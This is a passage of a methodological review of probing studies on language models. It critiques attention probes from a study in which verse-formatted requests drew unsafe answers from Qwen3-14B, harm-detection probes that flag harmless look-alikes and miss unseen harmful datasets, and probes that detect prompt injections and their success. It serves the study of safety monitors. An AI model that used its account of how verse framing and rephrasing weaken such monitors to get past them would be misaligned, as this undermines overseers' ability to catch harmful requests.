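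The version that takes the least compute reuses the stored test predictions. It accounts for variation in which prompts are in the test data, but not for variation from training on different prompts. For verse safety, it would give a range of about 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.59 to 0.72 from the correction.

For the error bars to include variation from training, researchers would have to repeat the whole nested procedure on each bootstrap sample. All copies of a request must then go into the same fold, or the probe could train on one copy and be tested on another. *Estimating misclassification error*, a simulation study of small samples, found that a method combining the bootstrap with cross-validation consistently underestimated the error, sometimes substantially. A likely reason is that copies of the same case fell on both sides of a split. A bootstrap sample of 1,200 requests contains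 only about 760 different ones, so even with copies grouped, its probes learn from less varied data and may score lower than the original probe.

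## Control experiments and interventions

High held-out accuracy shows that a probe's features contain information that predicts the label. That information may reflect the property researchers meant to detect or something correlated with it in their data, such as prompt length. Control experiments can distinguish between these possibilities, but they can't show whether the model uses the property, because probing only involves observing the model. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model and check whether its output changes.

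Sorokoletova and colleagues take their format probe's high accuracy as evidence that Qwen3-14B recognises verse. Prompt length, empty token groups and authorship could each raise that accuracy, and the study reports no control experiment for any of them.

### Prompt length

The verse prompts are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts, and the features are mean attention weights per token. Suppose a head always gives 60% of its attention to the prompt. Its mean weight is 0.020 for a 30-token prompt and 0.006 for a 99-token prompt, so the features are lower for the longer prompt even though the head's total attention to it is the same. Standardising the features doesn't remove this difference, because it applies the same shift and scale to both formats.

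Prompt length alone could produce a very high AUC. If the logarithm of prompt length is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both formats, and a typical verse prompt is 3.3 times as long as a typical prose prompt, the two means are ln 3.3 = 1.19 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.5, length would have an AUC of 0.95. With a standard deviation of 0.31, its AUC would be 0.997, the same as the format probe's, and a prompt one standard deviation above the typical length for its format would be 1.36 times that length. Sorokoletova and colleagues give only the average ratio of 3.3, so it is unclear which case is closer to their data.

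They also report no classifier trained on length alone, so the length explanation is untested. Logistic regression on the log token count, with the same folds, would test it without new model runs. If this classifier scored about as well as the format probe, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that attention carries information about verse beyond length. If its AUC were 0.8, the attention features would clearly contain more than length information.

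Another check is to divide each group's mean weight by the mean weight over the whole prompt. In the example above, a group with a mean weight of 0.020 in the short prompt and 0.006 in the long one would have a ratio of 1 in both. The correction would be only approximate for the poetry features, because the maximum over heads does not sum to a fixed total.

As a control, AlMarri tested whether length alone could predict if a sentence is grammatically acceptable. One classifier received only the number of tokens, and another received the word count, character count and average word length. Both labelled every test sentence acceptable, so their predictions had no correlation with the labels. Predictions from attention statistics had a correlation of 0.639 on familiar types of sentences.

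Length is thus unlikely to explain most of that score, but this control could miss a weak effect. About 70% of the training sentences were acceptable, so a classifier with a little information from length might give every sentence a probability above one half and label them all acceptable. Its scores could still rank the sentences better than chance, which would show up in the AUC.

AlMarri also warns that features can contain information about length even when a length baseline fails. The topological features encode length exactly, and the baseline's failure shows only that length is of little use for predicting this label. In the poetry data, length probably predicts the label well.

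### Empty groups and a single author

A plainly worded prose request may contain no figurative language. The mean weight on its figurative tokens is then zero divided by zero, and Sorokoletova and colleagues don't state what value they assign to the feature.

Setting the 12 figurative-language features to zero in prompts without figurative tokens would reveal the format. The distinction would come from the language-model judge, which labels the tokens by reading the text, and not from Qwen3-14B's attention. If 80% of the prose prompts had no figurative tokens and every verse prompt had some, a rule that classifies all-zero prompts as prose and the rest as verse would be right 90% of the time.

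Researchers could measure the combined effect of prompt length and empty groups by running the same procedure on artificial attention weights that are equal for every available token at each step. The resulting 72 features would still depend on prompt length and empty groups but contain no information about how Qwen3-14B distributes its attention. Only the part of the format probe's score above this baseline would be evidence about the model.

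Authorship is harder to control for, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the verse and none of the prose. Separating the effects of author and format therefore requires new prompts. In one test, DeepSeek-R1 would paraphrase prose requests as longer prose. If the existing probe classified the results as verse, it would be responding to length or to DeepSeek-R1's style. A second test would use verse by people or other language models to check whether the probe still works when the author changes. Both tests could use harmless texts, because the format label doesn't depend on what the text asks for.

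### Control tasks and selectivity

In a control task, a probe has to predict arbitrary labels, such as the tags Hewitt and Liang assigned to words. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, their linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points, while their MLP probe had only 4.5.

A control task must attach its arbitrary labels to something that occurs in both the training and the test data. Hewitt and Liang attach them to words. If each prompt in the poetry study received its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new prompts better than chance. The control accuracy would be about 50% however the real probe worked, so selectivity would add no information to the original score.

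Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to a case in which a probe could predict the label from position in the text. They took each hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. Their linear probe predicts this label from the state. However, states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far the reasoning has progressed.

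In an invented example with two positions and equally many states at each, 80% of states at the first position recover the answer and 20% at the second do. A probe that detects only position would have an AUC of 0.80.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe. For the origin control, they gave all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only if position can be inferred from the states. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between the label and the state. In the two-position example, a probe that uses only position would still have an AUC of 0.80 on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

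The mean AUCs over 25 tasks were:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can detect position to some extent. The low scores on the within-position control show that this doesn't help them much, because success rates differ too little between positions. Selectivity against that control averages 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, and is positive for all 50 probes. The smallest value is 0.042, for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe's AUC on the real labels is only 0.524.

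These controls rule out position as the main explanation, but not question difficulty. Shuffling labels between questions removes any link between how easy a question is and how many recovering states it has. A probe that only recognised easy questions could therefore score well on the real labels and poorly on the control. Researchers could test for this by shuffling labels only within each question, which would preserve that question's success rate.

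The same method would work for prompt length in the poetry study. Researchers could sort the prompts into narrow length ranges and shuffle the verse and prose labels within each range. If verse and prose hardly overlapped in length, most ranges would contain only one format, so shuffling would change few labels. The control probe would then score almost as well as the real one. Selectivity near zero would mean this dataset cannot distinguish the effect of verse from that of length.

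For the injection study, shuffling the success labels within each of the six versions of the developer's instructions would measure directly how much of a success probe's AUC comes from detecting the version.

### Networks with random weights

Another baseline replaces the trained model with one with the same architecture but random weights. This is useful because a random network can make a property easier to decode without having learned anything about it, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits.

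For the poetry study, researchers would compute the same 72 features from a version of Qwen3-14B with random weights. That model would produce gibberish, so they would have to feed it the trained model's answers. The weight on each token would still tend to shrink in longer prompts, and empty groups would still be empty. The random heads would also respond consistently to particular tokens, such as line breaks, because each token has a fixed, though random, starting vector. This makes the random network a stricter baseline than uniform attention.

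If the random network's features predicted format with 98% accuracy, we could learn very little from the trained model's 98.5% about what training had taught it. That would mean the prompts are so different that even arbitrary processing preserves the difference. Qwen3-14B might still represent verse as a category, but the probe's accuracy wouldn't be evidence for it.

The random-network baseline would also help to interpret the safety probes. The random network does not affect whether Qwen3-14B refuses, so a probe on it could predict refusals only from properties of the text, such as topic or length, and from the opening of the answer supplied to the network. If this probe matched the safety probe's AUC, that score could be explained without reference to how the trained model works.

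### Words and phrasing in safety probes

Safety probes can also score highly by detecting words typical of harmful or harmless requests. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained SVMs to separate the two kinds of request, using the hidden state of the last prompt token in seven models. Accuracy was above 98% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The wording of the two classes differed so much that the probes' high accuracy is not evidence that they detect harm.

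Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. After GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests into different sentence structures, the probes correctly classified 82.7% to 100% of them as harmless.

The probes therefore depended heavily on how requests were phrased, although this test has its own confounds. The replacement words had to resemble the originals in sound or form, which made some sentences odd, and the paraphrases may have differed in style as well as sentence structure.

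When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100% on four datasets. The probes' poor results on harmless rewrites therefore reflect what the probes had learned, and do not show that the models can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

A fairer test uses harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. The XSTest benchmark contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the unsafe prompts use the same kinds of words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on the residual stream of four base models, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. Tsatsos kept each type of safe prompt in the same fold as its unsafe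 counterpart, so a probe could not learn the words of a test group in training.

Under these conditions, the probes had AUCs from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.508. The probe beat the text classifier in every fold for every model.

However, the advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark with harmful prompts and with harmless ones that sound harmful:

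| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions with no sensitive content, so their false alarms are not indiscriminate. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's margin over the text classifier on OR-Bench is only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlap.

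Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Those probes were trained on datasets in which alarming words predicted the label, whereas Tsatsos used training prompts in which such words occur in both classes. The difference suggests that the training data largely determines whether a probe learns more than keywords.

The response-safety probes in the poetry study also need a text baseline. If Qwen3-14B refuses requests about some topics more often than others, a classifier that only counts the words in the prompt could predict some of the refusals. Sorokoletova and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear whether their safety probes predict anything that couldn't be predicted from the prompt's wording.

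### Transfer to new datasets

A held-out test set from the same sources has the same accidental differences between classes as the training set. Testing on new sources can show that a probe relies on those differences.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the harmless instruction dataset Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions. On two unseen harmful datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes recognised between 0% and 43.4% of the requests as harmful. On Dolly, an unseen harmless dataset, they classified 79.2% to 95.2% of the prompts correctly.

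A poor threshold often cannot fully explain these figures. If all scores were lower on new data, a probe could miss most harmful requests but still rank them above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues report no AUC for these tests. However, in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. The probes may have learned to separate questions from instructions, because the harmful training examples were mostly questions while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. That would not help them detect harmful requests phrased as instructions.

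Training on more varied data seems to help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 datasets, repeatedly training a probe on 12 of them and testing it on the remaining one. Nine of the datasets each contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so with random folds a probe could classify most test prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from.

The probes read the residual stream at the last token. They had to rank the harmful prompts of each unseen dataset above a shared pool of harmless ones. David and Fomin, who work at the AI security company Zenity, also report recall at a threshold that flags only 1% of the harmless prompts. Their results for the nine datasets with harmful prompts give:

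| Model | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC | Mean recall | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 31% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 30% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.83 | 18% | 2% |

The ranking transfers to new datasets much better than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but the low recall would be a serious problem for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. Thresholds also transfer badly. The threshold Tsatsos set caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

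In Tsatsos's experiments, changing the model affected the probes' AUC less than changing the prompts did. He applied the probes unchanged to two models derived from each base model, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on another model's written reasoning. On XSTest, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Switching from XSTest to OR-Bench with the same base model lowered it by 0.09 to 0.24.

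David and Fomin also ran controls that help explain an improvement. They appended an instruction to each prompt asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the mean AUC by 3.8 points. Asking for a classification as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, raised it by 3.6 points, while an unrelated sentence about the ocean lowered it by 0.1. Most of the improvement in ranking thus came from asking the model to classify, and little from the meaning of the labels. The meaning did matter for recall at the strict threshold, which rose by 19.6 percentage points with the meaningful labels and fell by 8.4 with "A" and "B".

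For the format probe, a comparable test would use verse and prose from several sources and hold out one source at a time. For the safety probes, it would train on one benchmark's requests and test on another's. Neither test could show whether the model uses what the probe detects, because a probe can detect a property in every dataset even if that property has no effect on the output.

### Attention as an explanation

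Attention weights are part of a model's computation, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether they explain its output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found only a weak correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance scores, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. They also constructed very different attention weights that led to the same predictions.

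An attention head can produce the same output from different attention weights. Suppose a head reads three tokens whose values are the numbers 2, 4 and 3. Its output is 3 with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and also with weights of 0, 0 and 1. Someone who looked only at the weights would say that the head relied on the first two tokens in one case and on the third in the other, but the rest of the model receives the same number in both.

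Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Sorokoletova and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that attention does have explanatory content if the alternative weights have to resemble ones that could realistically occur. The disagreement is partly about which alternatives are relevant. If a trained model would never produce the second set of weights in the example, we can learn little from it about how the model normally reaches its output, though it does show that the weights alone don't determine the result.

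Sorokoletova and colleagues use attention as a diagnostic signal. A probe can predict an outcome from attention weights even if the weights have no influence on it. But they also argue that a high format score and a low safety score help to explain why a model can recognise verse and still give harmful answers. This is a causal claim, and probes alone cannot support it.

### What an intervention adds

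In a probing study, attention and output both depend on the prompt. If they vary together, attention may influence the output, or both may follow from some other property of the text. An intervention keeps the prompt fixed and changes only an internal quantity, so any change in the output must be an effect of the intervention.

To test the effect of attention to figurative language, for example, researchers could halve each head's weights on figurative tokens while the model answers a verse prompt, and check whether the answer changes from unsafe to safe. Because each head's weights must still sum to 1, reducing some raises the others. If a head's weights are 0.5 on figurative tokens, 0.3 on punctuation and 0.2 on the rest, halving the first and rescaling gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The intervention cannot change attention to figurative tokens alone. Researchers would therefore need a comparison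 in which they change equally large weights on randomly chosen tokens.

Researchers would also have to decide where to intervene. Each of the 72 poetry features averages many merged sets of weights, so many different changes inside the model would have the same effect on a feature. Perhaps only some of those changes would alter the model's answer.

A simpler intervention is to disable whole attention heads. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that safety-related behaviour depended on a small set of heads and that disabling them made models considerably less safe. This is hard to reconcile with the poetry study's suggestion that safety-relevant computation is not concentrated in attention. But disabling a head removes its whole output, so the finding doesn't show that the attention weights alone carry the signal.

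Changing a component can have no effect even though the model normally uses it, for instance because other heads do the same job. An effect can also be misleading if the intervention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore rotated a hidden state without changing its length, since larger disturbances can degrade a model's output in general.

The choice of direction strongly affected accuracy in their experiment. With the direct-answer prompt, accuracy was 46% on LLaMA and 52% on Qwen. The direction for each question was the average of its recovering states minus half the average of its failed states. Rotating the last hidden state of the prompt to this direction raised accuracy to 85% and 86%. Rotating it to the average of the failed states lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%. Both averages come from the same chain of reasoning, so the comparison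 controls well for the general effects of inserting such a state.

The intervention is not a practical way to correct errors, because sorting states into recovering and failed requires knowing the right answer. The directions may also contain the answer itself. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task and applied the result to every question, the benefit disappeared, with accuracies of 46% and 50%. The probes could still tell recovering from failed states on questions they had not seen, so the two kinds of state differ in a way that is shared across questions.

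Liu found a similar gap with medical questions. A linear probe could partly predict whether an answer was correct, but steering the residual stream along fixed linear directions did not correct the errors. A signal that an answer is probably wrong does not contain the right answer. The signal may also reflect the question's difficulty, which steering would not change.

Sorokoletova and colleagues intervened on the text of the prompts by adding or removing individual features of verse in 30 verse-prose pairs. On average, the safety of the answer changed in about 16% of cases. Such edits can show that the text affects the answer, although changing one feature often changed others, including the choice of words. The edits do not show whether the effect depends on the attention patterns that the format probe detects.

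For future work, Sorokoletova and colleagues propose looking for a direction in the model's hidden states that represents verse and testing whether weakening it makes answers to verse prompts safer. If weakening this direction made answers safer and weakening random directions of the same size did not, that would be much stronger evidence that the representation of verse contributes to unsafe answers than the format probe's accuracy is. If weakening it had no effect, the representation might still matter, because the influence of verse could differ between requests, as the useful directions differed between questions in Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment.

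## What the penalty and the feature scale do to the coefficients

The sizes of a probe's coefficients depend partly on the penalty and the scale of the features, both of which researchers choose before training, so they don't reliably rank the features by importance. In the poetry study, these choices alone could explain why punctuation dominates the plot of the format probe's coefficients.

### Three penalties

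Let ℒ be the sum of the losses over the training examples. The three common penalties lead to these objectives:

- L1: ℒ + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|
- L2: ℒ + (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²
- elastic net: ℒ + λ [α Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²]

The strength λ is the inverse of the parameter C in the poetry study. The L1 ratio α sets the mix of the two penalties, from pure L2 at 0 to pure L1 at 1.

The L1 penalty grows by λ for each unit of a coefficient's size, however small the coefficient is. A coefficient therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers the loss by more than λ per unit. The slope of the L2 penalty is λw, which shrinks to zero as the coefficient w does, so even a barely useful feature gets a small coefficient.

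### Two nearly identical features

Suppose the second of two features is always 0.99 times the first, and fitting the data requires a combined effect of w₁ + 0.99w₂ = 4. All pairs of coefficients that satisfy this equation give the same predictions, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

| Penalty | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| L2 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| Elastic net, α = 0.9 | 2.07 | 1.95 |

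The L1 penalty keeps only the first feature, because the second varies 1% less and would need a larger coefficient, 4.04, to make the same predictions alone. If the second feature varied 1% more than the first, L1 would keep only the second. Someone who saw only the L1 coefficients might conclude that only one feature matters, even though either would predict equally well.

Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced the elastic net in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They describe a model that stays about as sparse as with L1 but has a grouping effect, meaning that strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together.

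The strength of this effect depends on the L1 ratio and on the size of the coefficients. Take two standardised features, the second of which is a noisy copy of the first, with correlation r and no further information about the label. If the first has coefficient w, the elastic net leaves out the copy whenever:

r ≤ α / (α + (1 − α)|w|)

This follows from how fast the penalty grows with each coefficient. At the optimum, increasing the size of the first coefficient, w, lowers the loss at a rate of λ(α + (1 − α)|w|). Increasing the copy's coefficient from zero lowers the loss r times as fast, and the copy enters the model only if that rate exceeds λα.

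Qin and colleagues chose the elastic net, with an L1 ratio of 0.9, to make the selection of heads more stable. Their example head from the presence probe has a coefficient of −0.194, so a noisy copy of that head would need a correlation above 0.98 with it to get a nonzero coefficient. For their example from the success probe, with a coefficient of −1.260, a correlation of 0.88 would be enough. With coefficients as small as the first, the elastic net behaves almost like L1.

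### Unstable selections in language models

Researchers have used the neurons an L1 penalty selects as evidence that those neurons are responsible for a model's behaviour. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined one such claim, about neurons associated with made-up answers, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They gave questions to the open-weight model Gemma 3 4B and computed one feature for each of its 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They then trained an L1 probe on these features to predict whether the model's answer was correct or made up. The probe kept four to ten neurons per dataset, and its AUC ranged from 0.628 on general web questions to 0.974 on biomedical ones.

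Of the 22 neurons the probe selected across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it left out. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples of each dataset, the selections changed considerably. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of neurons they shared divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. For two selections of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six.

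They also refitted the probe with L2 and compared its highest-ranked neurons with the L1 selection. At most a quarter of the L1 neurons also ranked highest under L2, and on one dataset none did. This comparison is less informative than the bootstrap because L2 spreads the weight over so many neurons that small differences can determine which ones rank highest.

Different sets of selected neurons could still carry much of the same information. The probes for biomedical and web questions shared no neurons, but the web probe had an AUC of 0.809 on the biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons are useful for detection but are not the only place the signal appears. Their evidence comes from two closely related models, and they describe their thresholds for a worrying result as rules of thumb.

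In the poetry study, the L1 format probe kept 39 of 72 features. Many of the 72 are probably correlated, because they measure attention to the same tokens in successive phases or neighbouring layers. A feature with a coefficient of zero may therefore be as informative about format as one that the probe kept.

### Stability selection

Stability selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) is one way to find features that L1 selects reliably. Researchers fit the L1 model many times, each time on a random half of the examples, and keep only the features selected in a large share of the runs, such as 90%.

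Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, which removed any real relation between the shuffled genes and the outcome. An L1 model with its penalty chosen by cross-validation still included 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection clearly separated at least four of the six unshuffled genes from the shuffled ones, and a version that also randomised the penalty separated all six.

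The result is relevant to the poetry study because Sorokoletova and colleagues chose C by cross-validated AUC. A penalty that gives good predictions can be too weak to exclude irrelevant features, since small coefficients on a few such features barely worsen the predictions.

Stability selection also limits the expected number of false selections, V. If p is the number of features, q the average number selected per run and π the required share of runs, then:

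E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 72 features and π = 0.9, selecting 39 features per run gives a bound of 26, which is too high to be useful. A stronger penalty that selects seven per run would lower it to 0.85. For the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the bound is 0.11 with ten heads per run and 43 with 200. The guarantee is therefore practical for a sparse probe, such as the one that detects whether an injection is present, but not for one that keeps hundreds of heads.

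The bound assumes that the procedure treats all irrelevant features alike. This is doubtful for attention features, because an irrelevant head may be strongly correlated with a relevant one. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) gives a later version without this assumption, which limits how many features with a low probability of selection end up in the final set.

Near-duplicate features are still a problem. If L1 picks each of two interchangeable features in about half the runs, both miss a 90% cutoff, even though one or the other is selected every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that researchers can also count how often at least one member of a group is selected. In the poetry study, a group could be all 12 punctuation features. The verse and prose versions of a request should go in the same random half.

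### Few heads for presence, many for success

In the injection study, the presence probe for Qwen3-8B keeps only about ten heads per task, most of them with negative coefficients. The success probe typically keeps 100 to 300, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative coefficients. Qin and colleagues infer that a small set of heads captures the presence of an injection, while evidence about its success is spread more widely.

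The counts alone are weak evidence for this because the penalties differ. Qin and colleagues set λ to 1,200 for the presence probe and 20 for the success probe, with an L1 ratio of 0.9 for both. A penalty 60 times as strong would usually leave fewer heads in the probe, whichever label it predicts.

Their sweeps over λ and α, on sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, are more informative. As the penalty on the presence probe grows, most heads drop out while the AUC stays at 1.000. It falls to chance only when the penalty has removed all the useful heads. The success probe's AUC declines gradually as either setting increases, and many more heads remain active. This supports the claim that a probe needs more heads to predict success than to detect an injection.

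However, the sweeps do not show that only ten heads carry information about presence. Once those heads predict the label perfectly, the L1 penalty discourages giving weight to others that carry the same information. Qin and colleagues note that many heads are redundant for detection. Researchers could measure how widespread the information is by removing the ten selected heads, training a new probe on the rest and repeating until the AUC falls.

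Qin and colleagues also found that the two probes' coefficient vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the probes rely largely on different heads. They take this as support for their view that noticing an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct internal phenomena. But chance alone would produce low overlap, since random sets of ten and 200 heads from 1,152 would share only about two. The L1 penalty could also keep one head for the presence probe and a close duplicate for the success probe. The presence score's AUC of only 0.707 for predicting success is better evidence that the two signals differ, because it does not depend on which of several similar heads the penalty kept.

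### Why the scale of a feature matters

A head's attention to punctuation can be recorded as a share, such as 0.05, or as the equivalent percentage, 5. The coefficient for the percentage needs to be only a hundredth as large to have the same effect on the prediction, so its L1 penalty is 100 times smaller and its L2 penalty 10,000 times smaller. The penalty therefore favors features on a larger numerical scale. Without a penalty, the change of units would not affect the predictions.

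Standardising removes this advantage by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Each coefficient then gives the change in log-odds per standard deviation of its feature. To get coefficients in the original units, researchers can fit the probe on standardised features and then divide each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes on hidden states.

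For L2, the size of the advantage is easy to estimate for a single centred feature with spread s. Let β be its coefficient without a penalty, and suppose the effect is small enough that the predicted probabilities stay near one half. With n examples, the loss is then approximately a constant plus (n s²/8)(w − β)². Adding the penalty w²/(2C) and minimising the sum gives:

w = β × k / (k + 1), where k = C n s² / 4

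The penalty leaves a fraction k/(k + 1) of the effect. This fraction depends on the square of the feature's spread, so the penalty removes almost all of the effect of a feature that varies little.

### The plot of the format coefficients

Sorokoletova and colleagues used two probes for the format results. The probe with an accuracy of 0.985 had an L1 penalty, standardised features and a tuned C. To plot the coefficients, they refitted the probe with an L2 penalty, C = 1 and raw features. They argue that this puts the coefficients on the original attention scale and makes them "directly comparable across features".

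The coefficients do share the same unit, which is log-odds per unit of mean attention weight. Their sizes are still not comparable as measures of importance. Consider two uncorrelated features that are equally informative, each raising the log-odds of verse by 1 per standard deviation when there is no penalty. Their spreads are 0.02 and 0.002. With C = 1 and 1,918 training prompts, about the size of each training set in five-fold cross-validation, the formula gives:

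| | Spread 0.02 | Spread 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient without penalty | 50 | 500 |
| Fraction that survives | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Raw coefficient with penalty | 8 | 1 |
| Effect per standard deviation with penalty | 0.16 | 0.002 |

The two features predict format equally well, but without a penalty, the one that varies less has the larger raw coefficient. The penalty reverses the order, and the plot would show the bar for the more variable feature eight times as tall as the other. Multiplying the plotted coefficients by the features' standard deviations would widen the gap to a factor of more than 80.

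These spreads are invented, and the study does not report the real ones. Under the formula, a feature needs a spread of about 0.05 to keep half of its effect and 0.14 to keep 90%. Spreads that large are probably uncommon among features that average attention over many tokens.

The real features are also correlated, and the penalty shrinks an effect less when many features share it than when it comes from only one. But the L2 penalty still gives features that share an effect coefficients in proportion to their spreads. If two features rise and fall together and one varies ten times as much, its coefficient is ten times as large.

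This matters most for punctuation, which has by far the largest coefficients in the plot, followed by function words. Both groups predict prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues observed that function words consistently receive high attention and cite other work showing that punctuation can too. Features with high average attention weights tend to vary more in absolute terms, so an L2 penalty on raw features would favour both groups even if they were no more informative than the others.

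Prompt length could also explain the direction of the effect. If every weight were 3.3 times smaller in verse because the verse prompts are longer, a punctuation feature with a mean of 0.05 in prose would fall to 0.015 in verse, while a feature with a mean of 0.005 would fall to 0.0015. The relative change is the same, but the absolute drop is ten times as large for punctuation. When the L2 penalty is strong, coefficients are roughly proportional to the absolute differences between the classes. The probe would then give punctuation a large coefficient pointing towards prose, as in the plot, even if the model's heads treated punctuation the same way in verse and prose.

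Feature scale may also affect two other conclusions that Sorokoletova and colleagues draw from the plot. They suggest that the model determines the format early in its answer and that the strongest patterns are in layers 1 to 6. As the answer grows, the prompt shares attention with more generated tokens, so the features for later phases probably have lower values and smaller spreads. Averaging over 33 layers probably also reduces the spread of the features for layers 7 to 39. In both cases, the penalty would favour the features that appear strongest in the plot.

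The plot's error bars show the variation between folds but not this bias, because the penalty affects every fold in the same way. Sorokoletova and colleagues also report no accuracy for the refitted probe, so it is unclear how well the plotted coefficients predict format.

Refitting the L2 probe on standardised features would be a simple remedy. All spreads would be 1, k would be about 480, and both features in the example would keep 99.8% of their effect. If punctuation still had the largest coefficients, the penalty's bias toward features with large spreads could not explain this, but prompt length still could.

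### Penalty strength and the stability of a direction

The coefficients of a probe on hidden states define a direction in the space of those states. Researchers can add a multiple of this direction to a hidden state to steer the model, so they want a direction that doesn't change much when the training data change slightly.

Gao and colleagues tested how the penalty affects this stability. Their method, RAPTOR, is logistic regression with an L2 penalty on standardised hidden states, with λ chosen by accuracy on validation data. They compared it with a fixed penalty equivalent to C = 1, the value used in the refitted poetry probe. For each layer, they removed a random 20% of the training and validation data, trained a new probe, and repeated this 20 times. They measured stability as the average absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions, which is 1 if they all lie along the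 same line.

Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median stability was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. The direction was more stable with tuning in 15 of them. In a comparison of 36 combinations, tuning also raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, averaged over all layers. A default of C = 1 can therefore be a poor choice even when the features are standardised.

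Their theoretical analysis offers an explanation. It splits the learned direction into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it, which comes from noise. For two probes trained on independent samples, the similarity between the directions is approximately:

a² / (a² + σ²)

The similarity is 0.90 if the noise part is a third as long as the signal part, and 0.80 if it is half as long. The penalty changes both lengths, so the best penalty strength depends on how much the penalty reduces the noise relative to the signal. The formula does not apply directly to the measured values, because any two of the 20 training runs share most of their data. Directions from entirely new samples would probably agree less.

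The difference between the two classes' mean hidden states was more stable on average over layers than RAPTOR's direction, but its accuracy was 7.2 percentage points lower. As an L2 penalty becomes very strong, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the class means on the scale used for training. A stronger penalty can therefore make the direction more stable while keeping the probe from using information about how features vary together.

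Gao and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for steering, but they count an intervention as successful when the probe's own output reaches a target. They calculated the size of each intervention from that output, so the high rate mostly follows from the method. A separate test on film prompts is more relevant because it evaluated the text the model produced. In that test, RAPTOR's directions controlled sentiment better than those of a competing method, with comparable text quality, according to a language-model judge.

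### Penalty strength and success under intervention

Choosing the penalty for the best predictions can give a direction that has no effect on the model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They consider directions along which the activations vary independently of each other. With an L2 penalty, the probe's weight on such a direction is:

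w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

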